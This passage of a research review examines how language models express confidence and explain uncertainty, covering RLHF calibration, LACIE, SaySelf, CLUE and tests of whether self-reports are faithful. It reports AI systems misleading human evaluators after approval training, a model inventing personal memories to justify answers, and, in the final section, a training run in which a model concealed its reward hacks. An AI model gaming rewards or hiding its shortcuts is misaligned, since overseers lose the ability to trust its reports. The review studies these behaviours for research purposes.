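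Careful raters don't remove the incentive. If they spot a share $k$ of the wrong answers and reject those whatever the wording, the average approval is $s\,[1-k(1-a)]$, which still rises with $s$. To remove the incentive, raters would have to mark down a confident mistake more than a hedged one, which they can't do if they can only accept or reject an answer.

### What raters and reward models prefer

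Many chatbots learn from approval at some stage of their training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply the raters will choose. If the reward model gives two replies the scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that raters prefer the first is

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

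The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

Zhou and colleagues had a publicly available reward model score the same kind of unfinished replies about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula, the average gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that raters prefer the plain one. But the replies stopped before naming a city, so the scores for complete answers could differ less.

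The human comparisons used to train this reward model show a much weaker preference. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, and plain text 9% more often than emphatic text, so they seem to dislike hedging more than they like displays of certainty. A dislike of hedging is enough to cause a problem, since readers treat plain statements as confident ones.

Raters may also have rejected the hedged replies because they were less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones.

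Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by comparing two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). Two models trained on human preferences consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer.

They then trained Llama3-8B with RLHF in several ways. The table shows results on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and on questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

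| Training | ECE, CommonsenseQA | AUROC, CommonsenseQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLHF | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| The same prompts, retrained reward model | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| The same prompts, adjusted reward | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

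Ordinary RLHF lowered Llama's ECE in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and prompting style, probably because the model became more accurate, although Leng and colleagues describe it as making calibration worse. The third row is better evidence of harm. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the biased reward model scored the stated confidence directly. ECE rose above its pre-RLHF level on both datasets, and confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

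The last two rows show their remedies. In one, they retrain the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that people chose and low confidence on replies that people rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and removes the confidence score before the reply is scored. If the reply then scores $\hat r$, the recent average is $\Delta$ and the stated confidence is $c$ (from 0 to 1), the final reward is

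$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\Delta)(c-0.5)$$

High confidence earns a bonus on replies that score above average and a penalty on the rest.

Both remedies lowered ECE, but AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.58, so most of the benefit seems to come from lower average confidence. The reward is also linear in $c$, so the best report is always 0 or 1, whereas the Brier penalty discussed earlier rewards reporting the true probability.

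Neither remedy uses an answer key, so both are easy to apply. But the model's stated confidence then comes to track whether people would like the reply, which is the same weakness found in a reporter that learns to predict human belief.

### Whether approval training makes mistakes more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects the people who check a model's work. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers trained the first model with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. The second model's reward depended on whether its programs passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple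 tests.

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged story answers had three minutes for each one and could consult the story. The ten programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged right, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, reward for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
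| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. On the story questions, they also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. The trained model's invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. Wrong programs became harder to read and were more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether outputs were actually correct, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

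Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the experiment's code and found serious problems. Their ICLR Blogposts post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the reward models never received the stories, and that the model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The programming task was less affected, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off.

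Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They say the original paper's first author defended limiting the reward models' information because this matched an earlier study, in which human judges also lacked the full story. But those judges had other help checking the arguments.

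The original numbers are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They do illustrate that when neither the model nor the reward model can identify the right answer, training can reward only persuasiveness. The new result doesn't settle the question either, because the human evaluation was not repeated. The 28% of answers that were still wrong might have become more convincing even as the total number of errors fell. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general argument that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

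### Training with a listener and an answer key

The most direct test of checked reactions is Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*. Their method trains a "speaker" model on the reactions of a "listener", which is a second language model standing in for a person:

1. The speaker answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, and the prompt asks for wording that reflects its confidence.
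2. A program replaces the answer itself with a note that it has been removed. The listener has to decide from the remaining words whether to accept the answer.
3. The answer key shows whether each answer was right.
4. The speaker trains on pairs of responses to the same question, learning to favour the one with the better outcome.

Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one are tied as the best outcomes. Rejecting a right answer is next, and accepting a wrong one is the worst.

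The second step matters because language models don't judge an answer's wording separately from its content. Without this step, the listener accepted most answers that matched its own. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found a related bias. They showed language models statements that a speaker had called "likely" or "doubtful" and asked how sure the speaker was. The models' estimates depended on whether the statement was true much more than people's did. In one informal example, ChatGPT wrote a confident headline for a finding about climate change described as "probable", and a cautious one for a finding, also described as "probable", that vaccines cause autism.

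The ranking of outcomes sets how sure the model should be before it sounds confident. Suppose accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one is worth 1 point, rejecting a right answer 0 and accepting a wrong one −1. If the answer has probability $a$ of being right, accepting it is worth $2a-1$ on average and rejecting it $1-a$, so confident wording scores higher on average only if $a$ is above two thirds. This threshold is an illustration, because the method uses only the order of the outcomes.

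Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports treating wrong answers that people accept as the worst outcome. Participants played 50 rounds with an AI system, learning after each round whether they had been right to rely on it. During the first 20 rounds, the system confidently gave five wrong answers to one group and hedged on five right answers to another. At first, the hedging group made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the overconfident group. But once the system's wording matched its accuracy, the hedging group recovered to 98%, while the overconfident group reached only 86%. Each group had just 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth.

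LACIE training made the wording of Mistral-7B's answers more informative to the simulated listener, raising AUROC from 0.54 to 0.74. Training that preferred right answers to wrong ones, without using the listener's reactions, reached only 0.58. Across three speaker models, LACIE's advantage over this correctness-only training averaged 13.3 percentage points. The listener's reactions therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't show that using a listener works better than rewarding an accurate confidence number, because correctness-only training didn't directly reward well-chosen hedges.

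A simulated listener might respond to cues that people ignore, so the researchers also tested the method on people. Five annotators judged the original and trained models' answers to 100 trivia questions, half of which the original model had answered correctly. After the researchers removed cases where the annotators already knew the correct answer, 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained model remained.

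| Outcome | Original model | After LACIE training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Remaining items | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 79 | 78 |

Annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. If the model had only learned to sound less sure about everything, they would also have accepted fewer right answers. But the test was small and did not include the model trained on correctness alone. Some of the improvement probably came from replies such as "I don't know", which give annotators no answer to accept.

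### Whether the listener-trained model tracks its errors

The trained model's abstentions are further evidence that it learned something about its mistakes. Mistral-7B declined to answer 25% of the trivia questions after training, compared with less than 1% before, although its training data contained no refusals. The original model had been right on 33.4% of the questions that the trained model declined and on 61.6% of the rest. Random abstention would not produce this gap. The gap is moderate, though, and abstention alone would separate the original model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.61. Abstaining also lost the correct answers that the original model had given to a third of the declined questions.

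Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test what inside the model produces its hedges and refusals. The model might rely on a shortcut, such as hedging on every rare name. The training data make this plausible, because the researchers describe sampling the training answers for all their experiments from Mistral-7B, so two Llama models apparently learned from another model's successes and failures. The Llama models still tended to abstain on questions they had often got wrong themselves, but this could be because they learned which questions are hard for language models in general.

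Rewarding acceptance does not ensure that a model gives good reasons for its answers. After training, Mistral gave more details with its right answers and sometimes took an overbearing tone. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor happened, it answered correctly and gave as its rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The original model already invented personal memories to support its answers, such as having read about an event in school. LACIE's reward does not check such details, so training favours an invented memory if it persuades the listener to accept a right answer. A response can therefore convey the right amount of confidence while giving a false reason for it.

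### Scoring the reader's forecast

Whether a reader accepts or rejects an answer is a crude measure of trust. A reader might give one diagnosis a 60% chance of being right and another 30%, and need both figures to choose a treatment. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train a model on the probabilities that a reader forms after reading a whole paragraph.

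They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The reader sees a text $z$ and a question $x$, then divides 100% among the possible answers. If $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer $y$, the reward is

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

This is a proper scoring rule applied to the reader's confidence instead of the model's. If condition A has a 60% chance of being the right diagnosis and condition B has the remaining 40%, a note that leads the doctor to believe these figures scores −0.67 on average. A more assertive note that leaves the doctor 95% sure of A averages −1.23.

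In the first stage of training, the model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request, and another language model combines them into one summary. If 90% of the paragraphs give the same answer, the summary states it with about 90% confidence. The original model then trains on these summaries and learns to report how consistent its answers are. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards paragraphs that lead a simulated reader to accurate forecasts. Because the forecasts are scored against an answer key, this stage can correct the model's confidence in claims it makes consistently but wrongly, to the extent that the model can recognize them.

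Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in this way. People and language models made significantly better calibrated forecasts after reading its text than after reading text from models trained for factual accuracy, while accuracy was similar. The improvement carried over to scientific and medical questions and to writing biographies, which were not part of the training.

This definition makes a model calibrated only for a particular reader. Suppose readers add 10 percentage points to every number because they trust computers. A model trained on their forecasts would write "60%" when its chance of being right is 70%. Those readers would arrive at the correct figure, but someone who took the number literally would not. The model's written confidence would also no longer match its own estimate. Developers who use such a method should therefore test the model with several kinds of readers and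 also compare its stated numbers with its accuracy.

### What hedging words mean to people

A model's stated confidence is useful only if readers understand it, so Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, argue that language models should imitate some of the ways people communicate doubt. In most of the research they survey, models state their confidence as a number, but people often prefer to express their own doubt in words, which don't require an exact probability. A precise figure such as "52%" can also imply more knowledge than the model has, whereas readers usually take "50%" as approximate. Some people also find probabilities hard to interpret.

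Hedging can also protect trust. Ulmer and colleagues cite psychological studies in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but, when they turned out to be wrong, lost more credibility than speakers who had hedged.

Words express confidence less precisely than numbers do. People use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the subject. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if both conditions are equally common. A model trained on readers' reactions in each setting might capture such differences, which a fixed table of words and probabilities can't.

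People still agree enough on what expressions of uncertainty mean for them to be useful. Belem and colleagues asked 94 people what probability a speaker had in mind when using each of 14 phrases. Individual answers varied, but overall the estimates rose steadily from the least to the most confident phrases. Seven of the ten language models they tested interpreted the phrases much as people did.

Even when we know what a phrase means to people, a model may use it differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled human readings of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each, and used them to convert the phrases in a model's answers into confidence values. On one set of science questions, these values separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers better than two standard uncertainty measures. On a set of school maths problems, the AUROC was 0.41,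 below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means that GPT-4o's wrong answers tended to carry more confident phrases than its right ones.

Duan and colleagues then gave each phrase a new value, chosen to predict whether GPT-4o's answers were right. The values for the science questions were often far from the human ones:

| Phrase | How people read it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
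| "absolutely certain" | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The fitted values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, as they would after rescaling, so they are probably not literal accuracy rates. Some phrases may also have been too rare for a reliable estimate. The order of the phrases is more informative than their values. People take "very likely" as a stronger claim than "I think", but GPT-4o's answers were less likely to be correct when it said "very likely".

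With fitted values, AUROC on the maths problems rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. That helps a developer who processes the answers automatically, but a user who reads "very likely" will still give it the usual meaning, so the model has to choose different words to help the user.

Steyvers and colleagues tested what happens when a model's wording matches its internal probability. They had language models explain the same answers in three ways, saying that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The surer the wording, the more likely participants thought the answer was to be right. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "not sure" for a low probability. With these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right from wrong answers than with the models' usual explanations.

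People just had to understand the wording in this procedure, because the information about which answers were wrong came from the model. Participants improved only at judging the model. Their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most of them knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

### Expressing doubt as people do and doubting where people do

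Teaching a model to express doubt as people do is different from teaching it to be unsure where people expect doubt. The animal classifier from the earlier examples is right about 62% of the time on clear photographs with an odd texture, where people expect 80%. If it could write sentences and a developer taught it to express doubt as people do, it would choose a phrase that readers take to mean about 62%, such as "I think it's a cat". If the developer instead taught it to be unsure where people expect doubt, it would choose a phrase that readers take to mean about 80%. Both phrases would sound natural, but only the first would show readers that the classifier is less reliable on these photographs than they expect.

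In the first case, people determine what the words mean and the classifier's record determines how much doubt to express. Similarly, LACIE and linguistic calibration use listeners' reactions to determine what the words mean and an answer key to identify errors. When a model is trained on approval alone, people's reactions determine both what the words mean and how much doubt the model expresses.

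A model that learns from human writing may pick up people's doubts along with the words they use to express them, because people hedge most where they are unsure. People also adjust how confident they sound for reasons unrelated to doubt. As Ulmer and colleagues point out, someone might tell a manager "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" out of politeness, or overstate their certainty to win an argument. A model that copied these habits would sound human, but its hedges would partly reflect social conventions.

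## Training a model to say why it is uncertain

Some researchers train or prompt models to give a reason for their uncertainty, such as "the question is ambiguous" or "I do not know this period well", because users can't tell from a percentage or a hedge why an answer might be wrong. An accurate reason helps users decide what to do next. They can reword an ambiguous question, or look elsewhere if the model lacks knowledge.

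A model's stated reason for its uncertainty can be false even when its confidence is accurate. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers with 60% confidence, gets sixty right, and gives a reason for its uncertainty each time. Shuffling the reasons among the answers would not change the ECE, Brier score or AUROC, which depend only on confidence and outcomes, so the reasons need to be tested separately.

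### How SaySelf trains a model to give reasons

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained Mistral-7B to follow each answer with a reason for doubt and a confidence from 1 to 10. They started with 90,000 questions from HotpotQA:

1. Sample 100 responses to each question, each with written reasoning and an answer.
2. Group responses with similar meanings and keep one from each group.
3. Check these against the answer key and drop the question if none is right. Otherwise, use the right response as the training answer and the size of its group as the confidence label. A group of 40 gives a label of 4.
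4. Ask GPT-4 to compare the responses from the different groups and summarize, in the first person, why the model is uncertain.
5. Fine-tune Mistral to write the answer, the reason and the confidence, in that order.
6. Use reinforcement learning to improve the confidence.

In one example, the trained model was unsure where the Howard Centre was. It explained that the founding year would be 1903 if the centre was in Letchworth and 1920 if it was in Welwyn Garden City. Its sampled responses also differed on the location.

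The training reasons are based on disagreements among Mistral's own sampled responses, not on what people would find difficult. But GPT-4 is given only the responses, so it can describe what they disagree about but not what inside Mistral causes the disagreement. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, in which case GPT-4's summary could be unfaithful too.

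Fine-tuning weakens the connection further, because the trained model writes its reason after a single answer, without sampling others. It might use an internal signal of where its answers would differ, or it might have learned which doubts usually go with which questions, such as doubts about dates in history questions. *SelfReflect* (2025) tested whether 20 language models could summarize the range of answers they would give to a question. Honest summaries were possible when the answers were sampled first, a step SaySelf skips after training.

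The last stage doesn't check the reason at all. With $c$ for confidence and $y$ for the outcome, the reward is

$$R = 1 - 2(y-c)^2$$

Training can still change the reasons, because the model writes them before the confidence score. Reasons that lead to a better score earn a higher reward, whether or not they are true.

This reward is also a rescaled version of the Brier penalty under which Tan and colleagues saw accuracy collapse. SaySelf avoided that collapse, perhaps because its training was short. Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA was 35.9% with reinforcement learning and 37.1% without it.

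### How Xu and colleagues measured faithfulness

To test the reasons, Xu and colleagues again sampled and grouped responses to each question. GPT-4 then scored from 1 to 10 how faithfully the stated reason expressed the uncertainty in those responses. They used 100 questions per dataset, giving priority to those on which the responses differed. The table also shows calibration error (lower is better) with and without reasons in the training data.

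| Questions | Faithfulness, SaySelf | Faithfulness, best other method | Calibration error with reasons | Calibration error without reasons | Error of the best constant report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 8.3 | 6.7 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.6 | 7.8 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| StrategyQA | 5.5 | 8.1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| FEVER | 7.8 | 7.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
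| HaluEval | 8.5 | 8.0 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| ParaRel | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

SaySelf scored highest for faithfulness on five of the six datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute the exception, StrategyQA, to its true-or-false questions, which usually produce only one or two distinct responses. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human ratings.

This is a better test than asking people whether a reason sounds sensible, because it compares the reason with the model's own responses. But GPT-4 also wrote the training reasons from the same kind of comparison, so SaySelf's reasons may have scored well partly because they resembled GPT-4's summaries. Scoring reasons taken from other questions, or written by a second model trained on the same data, would show how much of the score depends on Mistral's specific uncertainty. Even then, a high score wouldn't show that the reason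 correctly explains why the responses disagree.

Training on reasons lowered the calibration error, especially on HaluEval and ParaRel. The experiments did not include a comparison with shuffled reasons, so the extra text may have helped whether or not the reasons were true, just as random cues helped in visual question answering.

Xu and colleagues call their calibration figures ECE, but their formula averages the gap between confidence and outcome for each answer, without first grouping answers by confidence. By that formula, a model that is right 35.9% of the time scores 0.36 by always reporting zero confidence. The last column shows what SaySelf would score on each dataset, given its accuracy, if it always reported zero or full confidence, whichever is better. SaySelf's actual score beats this baseline on four datasets, matches it on HotpotQA, and is worse on HaluEval. Xu and colleagues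 also report improved AUROC, which constant confidence could not achieve.

### Planting a known cause of error

A stronger test uses a cause of error that the researchers have introduced themselves:

1. Choose questions that the model reliably answers correctly.
2. Add something that leads it to a wrong answer, such as a misleading hint, and confirm that accuracy falls.
3. Check whether stated confidence falls by a similar amount.
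4. Check whether the stated reason names the hint.

The test also needs a decoy, meaning something that looks like a reason for doubt but doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose a model gets 95% of some questions right. Adding a misleading hint lowers this to 60%, while replacing a famous person with an obscure one the model knows equally well makes no difference. When researchers make both changes, the model reports 60% confidence and gives the reason "I don't know much about this person". Its confidence is calibrated and its reason sounds sensible, but the reason is false, because bringing back the famous person wouldn't restore its accuracy and removing the hint would.

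Xu and colleagues ran something close to the first half of this test, using some questions that the accompanying text did not answer. SaySelf's average confidence was 74% on answerable questions and 50% on unanswerable ones. This gap of 24 percentage points was the largest of any method, and the next largest was 13. But the comparison measured only confidence and not the reasons given for it, so a model with the same confidence scores would have done equally well even if it blamed an obscure name every time.

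### Explaining doubt in automated fact-checking

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full test. Language models were given a claim and two pieces of evidence. They had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral, and then explain their uncertainty. Fact-checkers need to know which pieces of evidence conflict, which a statement like "I'm 73% confident" doesn't show.

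The CLUE method requires no training. It uses attention weights in the model's final layer to find related phrases in the claim and the evidence. GPT-4o labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then gives the model the three most important pairs and instructs it to explain how they affect its confidence. A second version also steers the model's attention toward these phrases while the model writes its explanation.

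To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input. They measured uncertainty $u$ as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts, and calculated how much the insertion changed it:

$$\Delta u = |u(X) - u(X')|$$

Here $X$ is the original input and $X'$ the edited one. The faithfulness score is the correlation between $\Delta u$ and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, states the test's underlying assumption that a faithful explanation of uncertainty should reflect the important words that change the uncertainty.

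| Model and dataset | Plain prompting | CLUE | CLUE with attention steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

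When simply prompted to explain their uncertainty, all three models tended to mention the words that affected it less. CLUE reversed this, but even its best correlations were weak. If an explanation mentions half of the inserted words, a correlation of 0.1 means the mentioned words changed uncertainty by only a fifth of a standard deviation more than the others.

The score also ignores the direction of the change, so an explanation of doubt gets credit for mentioning a word that made the model more certain. And the random adjectives the test inserts may change the model's uncertainty with little effect on whether its verdict is right.

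CLUE explains only uncertainty that comes from the evidence it is given. Sun and colleagues note that uncertainty can also come from missing evidence or gaps in the model's knowledge. Because CLUE's prompt always supplies agreements or conflicts to discuss, its explanation could cite a real disagreement between sources when the uncertainty actually came from a medical term the model hadn't learned.

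Twelve people also ranked explanations of 40 claims. Each set of three explanations included one from each of the two CLUE versions, so random ranking would have put CLUE first 67% of the time. Across both datasets, people put CLUE first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. This is some evidence that CLUE's explanations are more helpful, but almost none that people prefer them overall. People ranked the version without attention steering slightly higher for quality, although the steered version had higher faithfulness scores.

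### Training models on measured causes

Developers can also use the results of such experiments as training data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what researchers would find if they examined or changed another model, or a copy of the same one. Some questions were about what kinds of input activate a particular direction inside the model, and others were about how the output would change after patching an activation or removing part of the input.

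The questions about removing input are the most relevant to reasons for doubt. A prompt might contain a question and the text "Hint: B". The researchers run the model with and without the hint to see whether its answer changes. They then train a copy of the model, the explainer, to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The explainer is trained on a measured effect, whereas SaySelf trains its model on another model's summary of disagreements.

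Explainers predicted the result exactly in 63.8% of cases when they started as copies of the model they were explaining, and in 58.1% when they started as a different model. This suggests that a model has some useful information about itself that others lack. But most of the score doesn't depend on that advantage, because a different model could often predict the effect of a hint too.

The advantage was larger for some questions about internal activations. Li and colleagues trained explainers on directions that already had descriptions, then tested them on whole activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the activation would be strong. The explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 49.7 out of 100, compared with 21.1 for one based on Qwen3-8B and at most 33.8 for one based on the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Part of this difference arose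 because the researchers had to translate Llama-3.1-8B's activations into a form that the other two models could use. An explainer based on Llama-3-8B, a closely related model that needed no translation, scored 49.3.

These explainers are fine-tuned copies, so they describe the original model, not their own state after training. They are also asked directly about a hint, which is easier than identifying it unprompted as the reason for doubt. None of the questions concerned confidence. To adapt this method to uncertainty, researchers could measure how much each part of the input changes a model's confidence or error rate, then train the model to name the part with the largest effect.

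### What numeric self-reports measure

Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this using ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. Eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then removed the question and rating before continuing the conversation.

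They compared the ratings with readings from linear probes trained to detect the same states in the model's activations. They took one reading over the model's last response before the rating question, and another just after the question, when the model was about to write its rating. Eight models each rated four states, giving 32 combinations of model and state.

The earlier reading was significantly and positively associated with the rating in 13 combinations, where it explained an average of 2.0% of the variation. The later reading was significantly and positively associated with it in 19, where it explained an average of 13.6%. Asking the question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position before the model's next ordinary reply. Asking about the length of the previous response moved it just as much.

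When the researchers steered a model along the direction for the state it was rating, the rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But they were not specific to the state being rated. A rating had a stronger association with the probe for its own state than with any of the other three in only 9 combinations, and chance would give about 8. In one model, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. Larger models' ratings were no more specific.

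The ratings therefore seem to measure a mixture of states at the moment of answering and to give little information about the state before the question. The later reading may overstate the connection, because the activations at that point could already represent the number the model was about to write. The probes might also detect the emotional tone of the conversation rather than a separate internal state. Martorell and Bianchi used compressed versions of the models and didn't let them reason before giving a rating.

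Confidence ratings could behave differently from happiness ratings. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that Gemma's stated confidence drew on a signal that the model had stored before it was asked for a rating. Researchers can also check confidence against right and wrong answers, which they can't do for happiness. Still, the lack of specificity in happiness ratings is a warning about the reasons models give for their uncertainty. If a request to rate happiness can draw on a signal for interest, a request to explain doubt could draw on a general signal of difficulty, and the model could then give a reason that usually goes with that kind of question. Testers should measure the model's uncertainty before asking for a reason, and ask about several possible causes to see whether its replies correctly distinguish between them.

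### Whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful

Plausibility could still be useful evidence if plausible explanations were usually faithful. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 questions per task and explained its answers.

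The researchers edited the input so that the correct answer changed. They then patched activations from the original run into the edited one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how much each patch restored the original answer. They repeated this for the explanation. Their faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of effects, so it is high when the same activations matter for both the answer and the explanation. GPT-4o scored plausibility on six criteria, including clarity and sufficient detail.

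The correlation was positive on both tasks they compared, and stronger on the one that asks which statement contradicts common sense. Larger and instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on both measures. But each data point seems to be a whole model, which would mean only six points per task, and then even a correlation of 0.8 would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yeo and colleagues also urge caution because of the small sample.

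A correlation across models also doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is more likely to be faithful. More capable models may both write better explanations and use more similar activations for the two tasks.

The faithfulness score doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct, either. In one example, a sentence described girls in a room with blue curtains, and the model correctly answered that one could not infer that the curtains were red. Its explanation, that the sentence gave no information about the colour of the curtains, was wrong but scored 0.74 out of 1. If a model gave a reason for its uncertainty, such a score could show that the reason and the uncertainty depend on the same part of the input, but not that the reason describes that part correctly.

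### When training penalizes what a model writes

Even if plausible explanations are often faithful in existing models, training could make them less so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high reward without doing the task as intended. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

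Mentions of hacking fell by 61% during training, but the share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The drop in mentions therefore didn't reflect better behaviour. In a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The drop came from a small training run that was not part of any production model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.

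The incident matters for self-reports because training changed what the model wrote about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Something similar could happen to the reasons a model gives for its uncertainty. Suppose raters dislike "I copied this from the hint" and prefer "the sources are ambiguous". Training on their ratings could teach the model to give the second reason while still following misleading hints.

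But this is not direct evidence about confidence, because the penalty discouraged mentions of a particular behaviour and didn't train the model to estimate its chance of being right. Written reasoning can also help a model solve a task, whereas a confidence report may come after the answer is complete. Developers can score that report against correctness, so a false number can lower the model's reward even when people find it convincing.

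A reason has no such protection unless developers also score it against a known cause. SaySelf's reward doesn't depend on the reason, so it doesn't correct mistaken reasons, but it also doesn't directly reward reasons for sounding good. Rewarding a model for naming causes that researchers have planted would correct some mistakes, but the model might learn to name only those kinds of cause. To check for this, testers would need to keep some kinds of cause out of training, preferably including ones that people don't notice, such as the texture that misled the animal classifier.
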